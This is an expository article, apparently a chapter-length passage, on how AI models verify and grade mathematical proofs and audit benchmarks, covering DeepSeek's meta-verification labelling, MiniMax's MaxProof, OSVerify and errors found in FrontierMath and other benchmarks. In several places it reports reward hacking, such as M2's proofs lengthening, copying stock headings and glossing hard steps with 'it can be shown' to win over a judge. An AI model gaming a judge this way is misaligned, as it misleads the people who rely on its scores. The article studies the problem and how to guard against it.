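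The result of a format check multiplies the whole sum. The proof score now comes from the verifier, and the score reward measures how close the generator's own score is to it. If a proof deserves 0 and the generator scores it 0, with accurate reasons, the total is 0.24. If the generator scores the same proof 1, the total is 0. For a proof that deserves 0.5, the total is 0.62 with an accurate self-assessment and 0.50 if the generator scores it 1. The total reaches 1 only when the proof is correct and the generator scores it as correct.

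As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and its proofs took human annotators longer to score. The team first gave the annotators several verifier analyses of each proof, so they could start from a list of possible faults. The annotators then mainly had to decide which of these faults were real, which the meta-verifier could already do.

### The labelling algorithm

The automatic procedure for one proof is:

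1. The verifier writes n independent analyses, each with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. For every analysis that reports faults, the model makes m meta-checks. The analysis counts as confirmed if a majority of them agree with its findings.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no reported fault survives the meta-checks, the proof gets the label 1.
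5. In all other cases, the proof goes to an expert or the pipeline discards it.

The procedure combines two rules discussed earlier: a few objections are enough to reject a proof, but a majority of meta-checks must confirm each objection.

Here are three invented cases with n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2. The correct solution in the second row multiplies out the product and applies AM-GM to x² + 4/x².

| Proof | The eight analyses | Confirmed analyses | Label |
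|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | Five give 0 and cite A4. Three find nothing. | Four of the five | 0 |
| Correct solution | Two give 0 and claim that the expansion is wrong. Six find nothing. | None | 1 |
| Solution B | Four give 0.5 and cite B2. One gives 0 and claims that B3 is miscalculated. Three find nothing. | The four that cite B2 | None |

Labelling Solution A takes 8 + 5 × 5 = 33 model calls. A majority vote on the eight analyses would also have rejected it, but only by five votes to three.

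Solution B shows a weakness in the rule as the team states it. B's lowest score, 0, comes only from a baseless analysis, so the pipeline can't assign it. The pipeline can't assign 1 either, because the fault in B2 is real. B therefore remains unlabelled, even though four confirmed analyses give it 0.5. A developer could fix this by removing unconfirmed analyses before taking the lowest score.

### How many analyses are enough

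If each analysis finds a particular flaw with probability 0.2, independently of the others, all eight analyses miss it 17% of the time (0.8^8), and the flawed proof then gets the label 1. With 64 analyses, the chance that all of them miss it is less than one in a million.

More analyses also produce more invented faults. Suppose each analysis of a correct proof invents a fault with probability 0.2, and the majority of meta-checks wrongly confirms 5% of these. An analysis then yields a confirmed but false objection 1% of the time. The table shows the results for k = 2, assuming that the meta-checks confirm every real fault and that all the analyses that report faults give the same score.

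| Proof and number of analyses | Right label | Discarded or sent to an expert | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, 8 analyses | 50% | 34% | 17% |
| Flawed, 64 analyses | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Correct, 8 analyses | 92% | 7% | 0.3% |
| Correct, 64 analyses | 53% | 34% | 13% |

With 64 analyses, requiring four confirmed objections instead of two would cut the share of correct proofs labelled wrongly from 13% to 0.4% and still catch nearly all the flawed proofs. But it would leave almost half of the correct proofs unlabelled, because even one confirmed objection prevents a label of 1. A developer therefore has to choose n, m and k together. A meta-verifier that is good enough for eight analyses may also not be good enough for 64.

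Running more analyses doesn't help catch an error that the model never detects. Meta-verification then has no reported fault to check, so the proof gets the label 1 and the next verifier trains on it as an example of correct work.

### What the paper discloses about label quality

The automatic procedure replaced human annotation entirely in the last two rounds of training. Presumably the team discarded the proofs it would otherwise have sent to experts. That would have left only the proofs the model could label, so the training data probably contained too few of the most difficult cases.

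Shao and colleagues report that the labels "aligned well with expert judgments" in quality checks, but they don't give the agreement rate, the number of proofs that the experts checked, or the share of proofs that the pipeline discarded. The most useful missing figure is how many proofs labelled 1 were wrong, because meta-verification can't correct that error. The values of n, m and k are also missing, so another team can copy the procedure but not the settings.

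### Results and who graded them

The final model could use a large amount of computation to search for a proof. It started with 64 proofs of each problem and wrote 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses per problem. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses.

| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam 2024, 12 problems | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
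| IMO 2025, 6 problems | 5 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024, 6 problems | 4 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's 2025 IMO gold-medal system on the basic half, close to it on the advanced half | DeepSeek's experts |
| IMO 2024 shortlist, 31 problems | Scores rose with repeated revision | DeepSeek's own verifier |
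| 91 in-house problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek's own verifier |

The highest human score on the 2024 Putnam was 90. The expert grades are good evidence that the system can write and recognise correct proofs, and the team reports that the proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. However, the three contests together contain only 24 problems. The results also don't show how much the automatic labels contributed, because the team didn't compare training on them with training on human labels.

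The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini on the in-house problems is much weaker evidence because DeepSeek's generator, unlike the other two models, was trained to get high scores from earlier versions of the verifier that graded it.

### MaxProof: a verifier built to accept few wrong proofs

MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, instead used outside frontier models as judges for its M3 model. According to its 2026 blog post *MaxProof*, its own models were not yet good enough at checking proofs to supply their own reward. The company designed the verifier to accept as few wrong proofs as possible, even if it rejected more correct ones.

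Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain this choice in *MaxProof*. Rejecting a correct proof usually loses only one training example among many, whereas accepting a flawed proof teaches the solver to write more proofs like it.

MiniMax had seen this happen with its previous model, M2, which it trained against a single judge with a grading rubric. The scores rose, but so did the share of proofs that the judge rated highly and an independent scorer rated poorly, from about 2.9% to 8.0%. The visible proofs nearly tripled in length, from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters. They increasingly used the same headings and opening phrases, and glossed over the hardest parts of an argument with wording such as "it can be shown".

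The M3 verifier has four layers:

1. Fixed rules give a score of 0 to empty, repetitive or overlong responses.
2. A language model strips out standard openings, headings and "verification" sections, so that a familiar style can't win over the judges.
3. Three judges read the proof separately. Two use a rubric based on a human-written reference solution, and the third looks for errors without a rubric.
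4. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

The rubrics need reference solutions, so this verifier can't label proofs of unsolved problems in the same way. DeepSeek's algorithm can at least be run on them, since it needs only the problem and the proof.

The two teams also deal with invented faults differently. MiniMax trained M3 to imitate the four-layer verifier with the reward

reward = 0.7 × match with the reference faults + 0.3 × match with the reference verdict

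The reference faults come from whichever judge gave the lowest score. Another model checks whether the verifier's list of faults points to the same places as the reference list and describes the same kinds of error. If the reference fault in Solution A is A4, a verifier that reaches the right verdict by faulting A1 gets a reward of about 0.3 instead of 1. Missing a reference fault also lowers the reward, but it doesn't lower DeepSeek's meta-verification score. Kong and colleagues also give their meta-verifier the experts' list of faults so that it can penalise missed ones.

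But MiniMax's procedure uses the lowest score without meta-verification, so it doesn't check whether the harshest judge was right. If that judge reports a fault that isn't there, the fault can become the reference that M3 learns to reproduce. This matters more for a verifier that has to explain its objections than for one that only has to reject wrong proofs.

MiniMax also had to stop the verifier from silently repairing proofs, a failure that Naik and colleagues observed in other models. Its prompts require the verifier to separate what the proof contains from what the verifier has worked out itself. MiniMax reports that this was among the changes that helped most.

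#### Searching for a proof under a fallible verifier

When M3 solves a new problem, the search method, also called MaxProof, starts with 32 proofs. M3 checks each one four times and keeps the lowest score. In each of up to ten rounds, it picks four promising proofs and writes two new versions of each, one that repairs the reported faults and one that takes a different approach. The search produces at most 32 + 10 × 8 = 112 proofs. It stops early only if two proofs have perfect scores, because a single perfect score might be a mistake. M3 then compares the top candidates in pairs to choose the final proof.

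With this search, M3 scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 IMO and 36 of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek's five solved IMO problems are also worth 35 points, but the two scores may not be comparable. According to LLM Stats' *IMO 2025 Leaderboard*, which lists the M3 result, two judge models do the grading and the lower score is final.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a later system in which two differently trained versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model each check a proof eight times. The search accepts the proof only if all 16 checks approve it. In an audit of 300 proofs, this rule accepted about 1% of the wrong ones. Requiring only 14 approvals raised that to 17%, and the looser rule accepted about one more wrong proof for every additional correct one.

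Checks by a second version of the model also helped, removing six of the eight wrong proofs that the first version had accepted on its own. A third version would have removed only two.

### Is the procedure circular?

DeepSeek's algorithm uses a model's verdicts to train its next version. One objection is that the model can't correct errors it doesn't detect, and each round may make it more confident in them. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI agents for research in economic theory, warns that a flawed lemma would go undetected if the models that propose and check it share the mistake. DeepSeek's algorithm also assigns a label of 1 when several attempts to refute a claim fail, which doesn't establish that the claim is correct.

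Optimising against a model's verdicts can reward how an output looks more than whether it is correct, as MiniMax found with M2. Mahdavi and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning improved their verifiers' scores for judging proofs but did not make them more precise on problems with final answers, where mistakes can be caught with an answer key. They infer that current verifiers often reward style or correct-looking procedure instead of mathematical validity.

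Shao and colleagues reply that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. To find the flaw in Solution A, a verifier has to identify the right thing to check, which is whether both factors can reach their bounds at the same x. Once an analysis includes the claim that they can't, a meta-check only has to compare x = 1 with x = 2. So if the model searches for faults many times and confirms the ones it finds, it can produce better labels than it would from a single check.

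The paper doesn't measure this difference in difficulty, but a later Stanford study does, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026). On research-level problems, gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions, where guessing scores 0.5, and 0.90 when it judged specific proposed errors. The two figures describe different sets of items, and some proposed errors may be easy to dismiss, so the gap doesn't translate directly into better verdicts on proofs.

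The team also tested the verdicts on proofs. Their method, OSVerify, looks for errors in the whole solution, then in its parts, and then in smaller parts. A validator judges each proposed error 16 times, and OSVerify rejects the solution if enough of the 16 judgments confirm any one error. The team compared this with running 16 ordinary checks of the whole solution and scoring it by the share of checks that rejected it. For both methods, they chose the threshold that caught the most flawed solutions while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones.

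| Benchmark | Catch rate, repeated whole-solution checks | Catch rate, OSVerify | Catch rate, OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval, research problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The team set the thresholds on the same solutions it used for testing, so the catch rates are somewhat optimistic for every method. OSVerify also used more calls in this comparison, but it was still ahead on FirstProof-Eval when both methods had the same number of tokens. Searching for errors and confirming them in separate steps therefore seems worthwhile.

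The results also show a limit to the reply to the circularity objection. Meta-verification can make a model's objections trustworthy, but approvals are still only as reliable as the search for errors. Training the validator didn't help on Hard2Verify, because the untrained one already confirmed nearly all the real errors that the search had found. The remaining flawed solutions passed because the search hadn't proposed the right error. On the research problems, even the trained version missed 38% of the flawed solutions.

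### Bringing in outside information

Each of these systems gets some information from outside the model. DeepSeek began with expert scores for proofs and analyses, and OpenAI's contractors knew which bugs they had planted. To train their validator, Nie and colleagues started from solutions whose correctness they knew. They labelled every error proposed for a correct solution as false. For flawed solutions, they gave the labelling model a reference answer and kept a proposed error as real only if at least three of five checks confirmed it. These labels aren't perfect, but the reference answer gives the labelling model information that the validator won't have.

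A different model can also find mistakes that the first one missed. With stronger commercial models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues examined, and human experts confirmed them. OpenAI's own models had overlooked these mistakes. The main conclusions held after revisions, so an automatic labeller might have done little harm by accepting the results. But a label of 1 for the written proofs would have been wrong.

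A developer can test how well a labelling pipeline finds flaws by planting some in proofs that experts have accepted. Removing one case from a case analysis, or dropping the equality condition from an inequality, produces a proof that should no longer be labelled 1. The share still labelled 1 estimates how often the search misses such flaws. OpenAI's contractors made their planted bugs harder to catch by checking that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. McAleese and colleagues caution that planted bugs differ from the mistakes that models naturally make, so a pipeline that catches every planted flaw may still miss many real ones.

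## Auditing and grading benchmarks with models

Benchmark makers use models for three jobs that are easy to confuse: auditing, grading and selection. In auditing, they look for problems whose listed answer is wrong or whose statement is faulty. In grading, they assume the answer key is correct and decide whether a response earns credit. In selection, they choose which problems go into the benchmark.

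The difference between auditing and grading matters most when a key is wrong. Suppose a benchmark includes the minimum problem, and whoever wrote the key made the same mistake as Solution A, so the key is 8. Models that correctly answer 9 then lose the point to models that repeat the mistake. A more accurate grader doesn't help, because it would still compare each response with 8.

### FrontierMath: errors in 42% of the problems

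FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities. More than 60 mathematicians helped develop it, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. Each answer is a number or other mathematical object that a program can check against an answer key. Other mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity, but second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about one problem in 20 (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024).

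That estimate was far too low. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid, but held back new scores until people had reviewed them. It released version 2 on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the totals, which work out as follows:

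| Part | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Epoch removed seven of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 but only five of the 128 in the other tiers, perhaps because research-level problems are harder to repair.

Neither the notice nor the changelog gives the share of flags that the human reviewers upheld. The May flags covered about a third of the 350 problems, or roughly 117. Epoch eventually changed 147, so at least about 30 had errors that the review had not flagged as fatal by May.

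The human reviewers probably missed so many errors because checking an answer key properly means solving the problem again. A reviewer who follows the author's solution can easily miss a dropped sign or a missing condition. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". A strong model can solve the same problem from scratch many times at little cost.

There had been earlier signs of errors in FrontierMath. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI pooled every run of every model it had tested and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. It guessed that those models would solve less than 70% even with unlimited attempts. Some of the rest were presumably out of reach because their answer keys were wrong. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records a misstated public problem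 that several models had been answering correctly as written.

Model rankings on version 2 were similar to those on version 1, but all scores were higher. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro earlier set a record on version 1 with 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Because these are different models, the gap reflects both real progress and the effect of the corrections.

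Later scores suggest that the corrected keys contain fewer errors than the first version. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists GPT-6 Astra at 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems, in a run that Epoch started on 30 August. At most one of those keys can therefore contradict the model's answers. Such a score would have been almost impossible if the first version's error rate had persisted. However, agreement with the key can't reveal an error that the model and the key share.

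### How often flags hold up

Four other audits relied on models and people to different degrees.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad expert-level benchmark. Outside experts judged each question, answer and reference solution. Several models attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts used the results to help decide which items to accept unchanged. Two outside teams independently proposed repairs for faulty items, and the internal experts chose or combined them. The team accepted 668 items unchanged and revised 1,143. It could not settle the other 689, which it published separately with a note of the expertise needed to resolve each.

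Ten of the 19 kinds of defect on the team's list concern only the reference solution, so not all of the 1,143 revised items had a wrong answer. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the new version on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose original question or answer was wrong.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to compute medical risk scores from patient notes. GPT-4 had extracted the facts behind the original labels. The team worked in three phases:

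1. Five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro examined each of the 1,047 test labels along with the record of how it was made. An item counted as a likely error if at least four runs found a clinically meaningful fault.
2. Five new runs computed the score from the patient notes alone, without seeing the old label. They could search the web, run code, and abstain if information was missing. If at least four agreed, their answer became the new label.
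3. Physicians worked through 50 of the cases where the old and new labels differed most. In most of them they saw neither label.

The first phase shows, with little effort, whether an audit is worthwhile. The second prevents the old label from influencing the new one, and the third reserves physicians' time for the cases where it matters most.

The team estimates that at least 27% of the test labels are wrong or can't be computed from the notes. Physicians reviewed 50 cases, with one physician per case, and agreed with the new label in 74% of them and the old label in 20%. So most of the challenged labels were wrong, but about a quarter of the replacements were wrong too. These percentages don't apply to the whole test set, because the reviewed cases were the ones where the old and new labels differed most.

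The errors affected training as well as scores, because developers reuse benchmark labels as rewards for reinforcement learning. A model trained on the new labels scored 13.5 points higher on physician-labelled cases than one trained on the old labels.

Simple disagreement with the answer key is a much weaker sign of error. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,140 questions from cybersecurity benchmarks on which a majority of models disagreed with the key. A second system checked 998 of these flagged questions using evidence from the web. It confirmed 238 errors (23.8%), dismissed 653 flags as false (65.4%) and put the other 107 in neither group. If those verdicts are right, replacing every flagged key with the majority answer would have introduced far more errors than it fixed.

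The fourth audit, Omni-MATH-2, relied mainly on a mathematician, who read all 4,428 problem statements twice. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) describe how they revised Omni-MATH, the olympiad set that supplied the hardest part of ProcessBench. They edited 647 problems and tagged 247 as unsuitable for grading against a short answer. They did not check the answer keys systematically, and some wrong keys turned up during grading.

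| Audit | What triggered expert or evidence-based review | What the review upheld |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | AI-assisted review | Share not given; errors in 42% of all problems |
| HLE-Verified | Every item reviewed | Not applicable; 46% of items revised, 28% unresolved |
| MedCalc-Bench | Largest gaps between old and recomputed labels | New label right in 74% of 50 cases, old label in 20% |
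| Cybersecurity benchmarks | A majority of models disagreed with the key | 23.8% of 998 flags |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Two judges disagreed on a grade | Key or question at fault in 14 of 100 cases |

The share of flags upheld depends on how many of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, so it is a poor way to compare flagging methods across benchmarks.

### Why disagreement favours the models

In an invented benchmark of 1,000 items, 100 have wrong answer keys. The auditor flags every item on which a model disagrees with the key, and experts resolve all the flags correctly.

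| Key | Model's answer | Items | Counted right before audit | Actually right | Counted right after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 630 | 630 | 630 | 630 |
| Right | Wrong | 270 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Wrong in another way | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Same mistake as the key | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| | Total | 1,000 | 640 | 690 | 700 |

The model flags 360 items where it disagrees with the answer key, but only 90 of those keys (25%) are wrong. If 400 keys in total were wrong and the model flagged correct and wrong keys at the same rates as before, 67% of its flags would be right.

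The audit reduces the error in the model's score from five points too low to one point too high. The remaining error always makes the score too high, because the auditor never examines items on which the model and the key make the same mistake. This error grows if reviewers see the model's argument and wrongly accept it. If they do so on 27 of the 270 false flags, the score rises to 72.7%, almost four points too high.

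A rise in scores after an audit is therefore weak evidence that the corrections are right, because scores would also rise if the reviewers had deferred to the models. Better evidence comes from experts who work out the answer without seeing either candidate answer, as the physicians did in most of their reviews. A specific counterexample is stronger still, because anyone can check it.

Ballon and colleagues give an example of a problem whose answer key is incomplete. The problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n², and the key lists (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). A model found that (9, 2) also works, since mn − 1 is 17 and m² + n² is 85, which is 5 × 17. A reader can check this in seconds without trusting the model.

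### Errors that the models share with the key

A model can give the same wrong answer as the answer key for several reasons. The problem may make a particular mistake likely, as the minimum problem does. An earlier model may have produced the key, as with MedCalc-Bench. Or the model may have seen the key in training and learned the wrong answer.

Because of the last possibility, who has access to a benchmark matters when auditing it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see most of the problems and solutions. Before the corrections, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of those that Epoch holds back. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 55% of those held back. Neither difference was statistically significant, so they are not evidence that OpenAI's access helped the model.

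The most direct protection against shared errors is to have experts check a random sample of unflagged items. If they solve 60 such items independently and find every key correct, the error rate among all unflagged items is probably below about 5% (3/60, at 95% confidence). Even three errors in the sample would be a reason to review every item.

Models can also hide a fault in a question by guessing what its author meant. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the writer of one misstated problem reports hearing that models still got approximately correct answers, apparently by inferring the intended question from context. An auditor should therefore ask models to list any assumptions they had to add, along with their answers.

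### An audit procedure

1. Save a numbered copy of the benchmark, so that old scores remain interpretable.
2. Have models from at least two developers solve each item several times without access to the key. Let them answer that the question is faulty or lacks information.
3. Flag an item if most attempts agree on an answer other than the key, if they split between several answers, or if several report a fault in the question. Start with the flags on which the models agree most strongly.
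4. In a separate call, give a model the question, key and reference solution, and require it to name the exact fault. Where possible, ask for something that a program or a reader can confirm, such as a counterexample.
5. Have an expert solve the flagged item before seeing the old key or the proposed one. If that would take days, as with many FrontierMath problems, the expert can check the named fault instead, preferably without knowing which side a model wrote.
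6. Give every repair to a second expert, who also checks that the item still tests what its author intended. Keep a separate category for items that nobody can settle.
7. Put a random sample of unflagged items through the same expert review.
8. Publish the number of flags, the share upheld, the errors found in the random sample, and the scores of the same models on both versions.

The people who decide on corrections may also have a stake in the scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Alibaba's Qwen team, which develops language models, took part in revising Humanity's Last Exam. Publishing the reason for each change lets outsiders look for signs of bias.

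### Grading short answers

Even with a correct answer key, a grader may have to recognise that two differently written answers are equal. Ballon and colleagues compared Omni-Judge, the original benchmark's judge model, with GPT-5 mini on 4,181 of the revised Omni-MATH problems. Both judges had the answer key and graded the same answers from five models.

The choice of judge changed the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first when GPT-5 mini was the judge, but not when Omni-Judge was. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and scored Kimi K2 Thinking about four points higher. An error that affected all models equally would not have changed the ranking.

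Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about an answer by GPT-5. They traced 14 cases to a wrong answer key or an ill-posed question. Excluding these, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements, usually because it misjudged whether two answers were equivalent. In one case, it treated two equal fractions as different.

The 96.4% covers only answers on which the two judges disagreed, so it is not Omni-Judge's overall error rate. If the sample is representative, Omni-Judge misgraded about 280 of GPT-5's 4,181 answers, or 7%, plus any that both judges got wrong. GPT-5's total score barely changed between judges, so Omni-Judge's errors for and against GPT-5 must have mostly cancelled out. A total score can therefore look correct even when many individual grades are wrong, which matters if a developer uses those grades as training labels.

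GPT-5 mini, the better judge, also made a mistake that Omni-Judge avoided. On the problem about pairs of integers, GPT-5's answer included all the valid pairs. Omni-Judge accepted it, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it was instructed to treat the key as correct. Letting each judge overrule the key would make grading inconsistent. A better solution is to add a second output field where the judge can report that the key looks wrong. The grade stays the same until an audit changes the key for everyone.

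Some problems can't be graded against a short answer. The 247 tagged items include 115 that ask for a proof, 54 that ask for an estimate and 61 that involve an image. In one geometry problem with a missing figure, GPT-5 correctly asked for the figure, and Omni-Judge marked that response wrong. In another problem, GPT-5's estimate was worth 18.44 of 20 points under the stated scoring rule, but the judge compared it with the exact number and gave no credit. A judge that was better at mathematics wouldn't fix these cases, because the problems need a different grading method.

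Faults in the rest of the evaluation software can affect scores more than the judge does. Berriche and colleagues found that one cybersecurity benchmark stopped models' output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reached a line break while it was still reasoning, so it returned empty answers. Fixing this and two related settings raised its score by 85.9 points. When the team standardised the settings across eight benchmarks, nine of ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. Evaluators therefore need to count empty and cut-off responses separately from wrong answers.

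### Grading proofs with a reference proof

A grader can't check a proof against a short answer key, but a benchmark built from published work can supply a reference proof. *TCS-BENCH* contains 300 theorems from papers at three leading conferences in theoretical computer science. Its grader gives Gemini 3.1 Flash, a cheap model, the theorem, the definitions and lemmas that the solver received, the published proof, and the new proof. It calls the model four times with these inputs and passes the new proof if at least three of the calls accept it.

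Suppose that each call accepts 90% of correct proofs and 30% of flawed ones, and that the calls are independent. The rule then accepts 95% of correct proofs and 8% of flawed ones:

- correct: 0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.948
- flawed: 0.3⁴ + 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.084

Four calls to the same model will share some blind spots, so the real improvement is smaller.

The grader's accuracy of over 90% was probably measured on the same 100 proofs that the team used to tune its prompt. The paper doesn't report separately how often the grader accepts correct work and how often it catches incorrect work.

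This uncertainty limits what we can conclude from the scores. The grader accepted proofs of 204 of the 300 theorems from GPT-5.6 Pro and 213 from Google's Colosseum system. If it misjudged 10% of the proofs, 30 results would be wrong, so grading errors could account for the lead of nine. Opus 5 scored only 33%, but it ran out of tokens before finishing 162 of the proofs. It passed about 71% of those it finished, which were probably easier than average.

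A reference proof can also mislead a grader. Rahman and colleagues suspected that a checker with the right answer becomes too lenient towards flawed work that reaches it, and a grader with a reference proof may do the same. It may also reject a correct proof that takes another route. A reference solution to the minimum problem might multiply out the product. A different solver could use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives

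(x + 1/x)(4/x + x) ≥ (√4 + √1)² = 9

with equality at x = √2. This proof is complete but looks nothing like the reference. A set of proofs for testing a grader should include correct proofs of this kind, as well as flawed proofs that closely follow the reference.

### When a grader and a solver are related

Google researchers led the work on *TCS-BENCH*, its grader is a Gemini model, and the top-scoring system also runs on Gemini models. The grader can clearly give high scores to other companies' models, since it placed GPT-5.6 Pro well above both Gemini models that worked without Colosseum. But bias toward related models could still affect smaller differences in score.

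Colosseum got its best result by writing one proof of each theorem with Gemini 3.1 Pro and another with Gemini 3.7 Flash, then using eight critiques by Gemini 3.7 Flash to choose which proof to submit. This raised the number of passes from 165 for the better model alone to 213. A perfect choice would have given 217. The critics had no access to the grader, but all the models involved were Gemini models, so some of the gain may come from choosing proofs with flaws that Gemini models tend to miss. Having experts grade a few dozen of the proofs where the choice affected the result would show how much.

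A model used as a grader doesn't always visibly favour models from its own family. GPT-5 mini gave GPT-5 about the same total as Omni-Judge did, and its grades moved a Google model into first place.

### A grading procedure

1. Sort the items by what a correct response looks like: an exact answer, an estimate with a scoring rule, or a proof. Send items that can't be answered as written to the audit.
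2. Compare exact answers by program first. Computer algebra can match unsimplified fractions, and evaluating two formulas at many values can show that they differ. Use a model for the responses that the program can't settle.
3. For proofs, give the grader a reference proof and say explicitly that other routes are acceptable. Where a complete formal proof exists, Lean can check it, and only the statement needs a separate comparison.
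4. Choose the number of calls and the passing rule with the procedure given earlier for combining checks, using expert-graded proofs from the models under test.
5. Hide the solver's name from the grader and remove standard headings and self-assessments.
6. Grade everything again with a model from another developer. If the ranking changes, have experts grade some of the disputed responses from every solver before publishing it.
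7. Have experts grade a random sample of the responses on which both graders agree. This catches errors that the graders share, and the results can also be used to correct the scores for grader error.
8. Fix the grader's version and publish it with the scores. If it has to change, regrade the stored responses of all models.

### Choosing which items to include

Models can help build benchmark items as well as filter them. For *TCS-BENCH*, a program found the theorems and lemmas in each paper, and a model identified which results each proof depends on. The team rejected papers with circular dependencies. Hiding a lemma that a proof relies on makes the task harder, because the solver must also discover and prove the lemma. One theorem can therefore supply several tasks of increasing difficulty.

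Automated checks then removed tasks that referred to missing figures, contained traces of the original proof or were too long. Models also checked that the task defined every object, that the target statement was unambiguous, and that the published proof established it. This last check can remove a sound task if the model can't follow a difficult but valid proof, which skews the benchmark toward mathematics that models already understand.

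Difficulty is the other common criterion. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert describes how the organisers of First Proof, a test on research problems, tried about 20 candidate questions on frontier models to see whether a model could already solve each one or come close, and whether its reasoning was on the right track.

Selecting difficult items by model score alone raises the share of items with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate items have wrong keys, and that a model answers 80% of the other 950 correctly. If the designers keep only the items on which the model is marked wrong, they keep 190 items with correct keys and nearly all 50 with wrong keys. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%, and the benchmark looks harder partly because correct answers to the faulty items are marked wrong.

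Filtering also disadvantages the model used as the filter, because only the items it failed remain in the benchmark. A new model with the same overall ability but different weaknesses would score higher.

A selection procedure can avoid most of this:

1. Remove broken items with simple programs, then have models look for undefined terms, missing conditions and leaked answers.
2. If a model rejects an item because of its reference proof, have an expert check the objection before discarding the item.
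3. Run several unrelated models on the remaining items and audit the keys of those that every model fails. Do this before using the results to judge difficulty.
4. Set difficulty by the combined success rate of these models, and keep some items that they solve. If every item defeats every model, the benchmark can't tell whether the models failed or the keys did.
5. Leave the models that took part in the filtering out of the headline ranking, or report their scores separately on a random set of items that nobody filtered by difficulty.

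## Which errors get past the checks

Any error that a verifier misses also gets past the grader, labelling pipeline or reward model that relies on it. The harm depends on the kind of error. A mistyped symbol in an accepted proof may be harmless, but a missing case can mean the theorem is false.

### Flaws that read well

Errors in well-written proofs often take one of five forms. The first three examples are invented, and the last comes from a benchmark described below.

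| Flaw | Example | What the verifier has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| A missing case | To prove a claim for every x with x² > 4, a proof treats only x > 2. | x can also be below −2. |
| A claim proved at one point and used everywhere | x + 4/x is decreasing at x = 1, so it decreases for every positive x. | It increases once x is above 2. |
| A theorem applied without its conditions | By AM-GM, x + 1/x is at least 2 for every nonzero x. | AM-GM needs nonnegative numbers, and at x = −1 the sum is −2. |
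| True bounds combined wrongly | Solution A: the factors are at least 2 and 4, so the minimum of their product is 8. | The factors reach their bounds at different values of x. |
| An unstated assumption | Only a circle meets the conditions for a shortest curve around a given area, so the circle is the shortest. | The argument assumes that a shortest curve exists. |

Researchers make the same mistakes. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, includes a test built mostly from errors that authors later corrected in their preprints. In one preprint, a proof applies an operator to an input that may lie outside the operator's domain. In another, a formula is stated as exact but holds only in the limit as a parameter goes to infinity.

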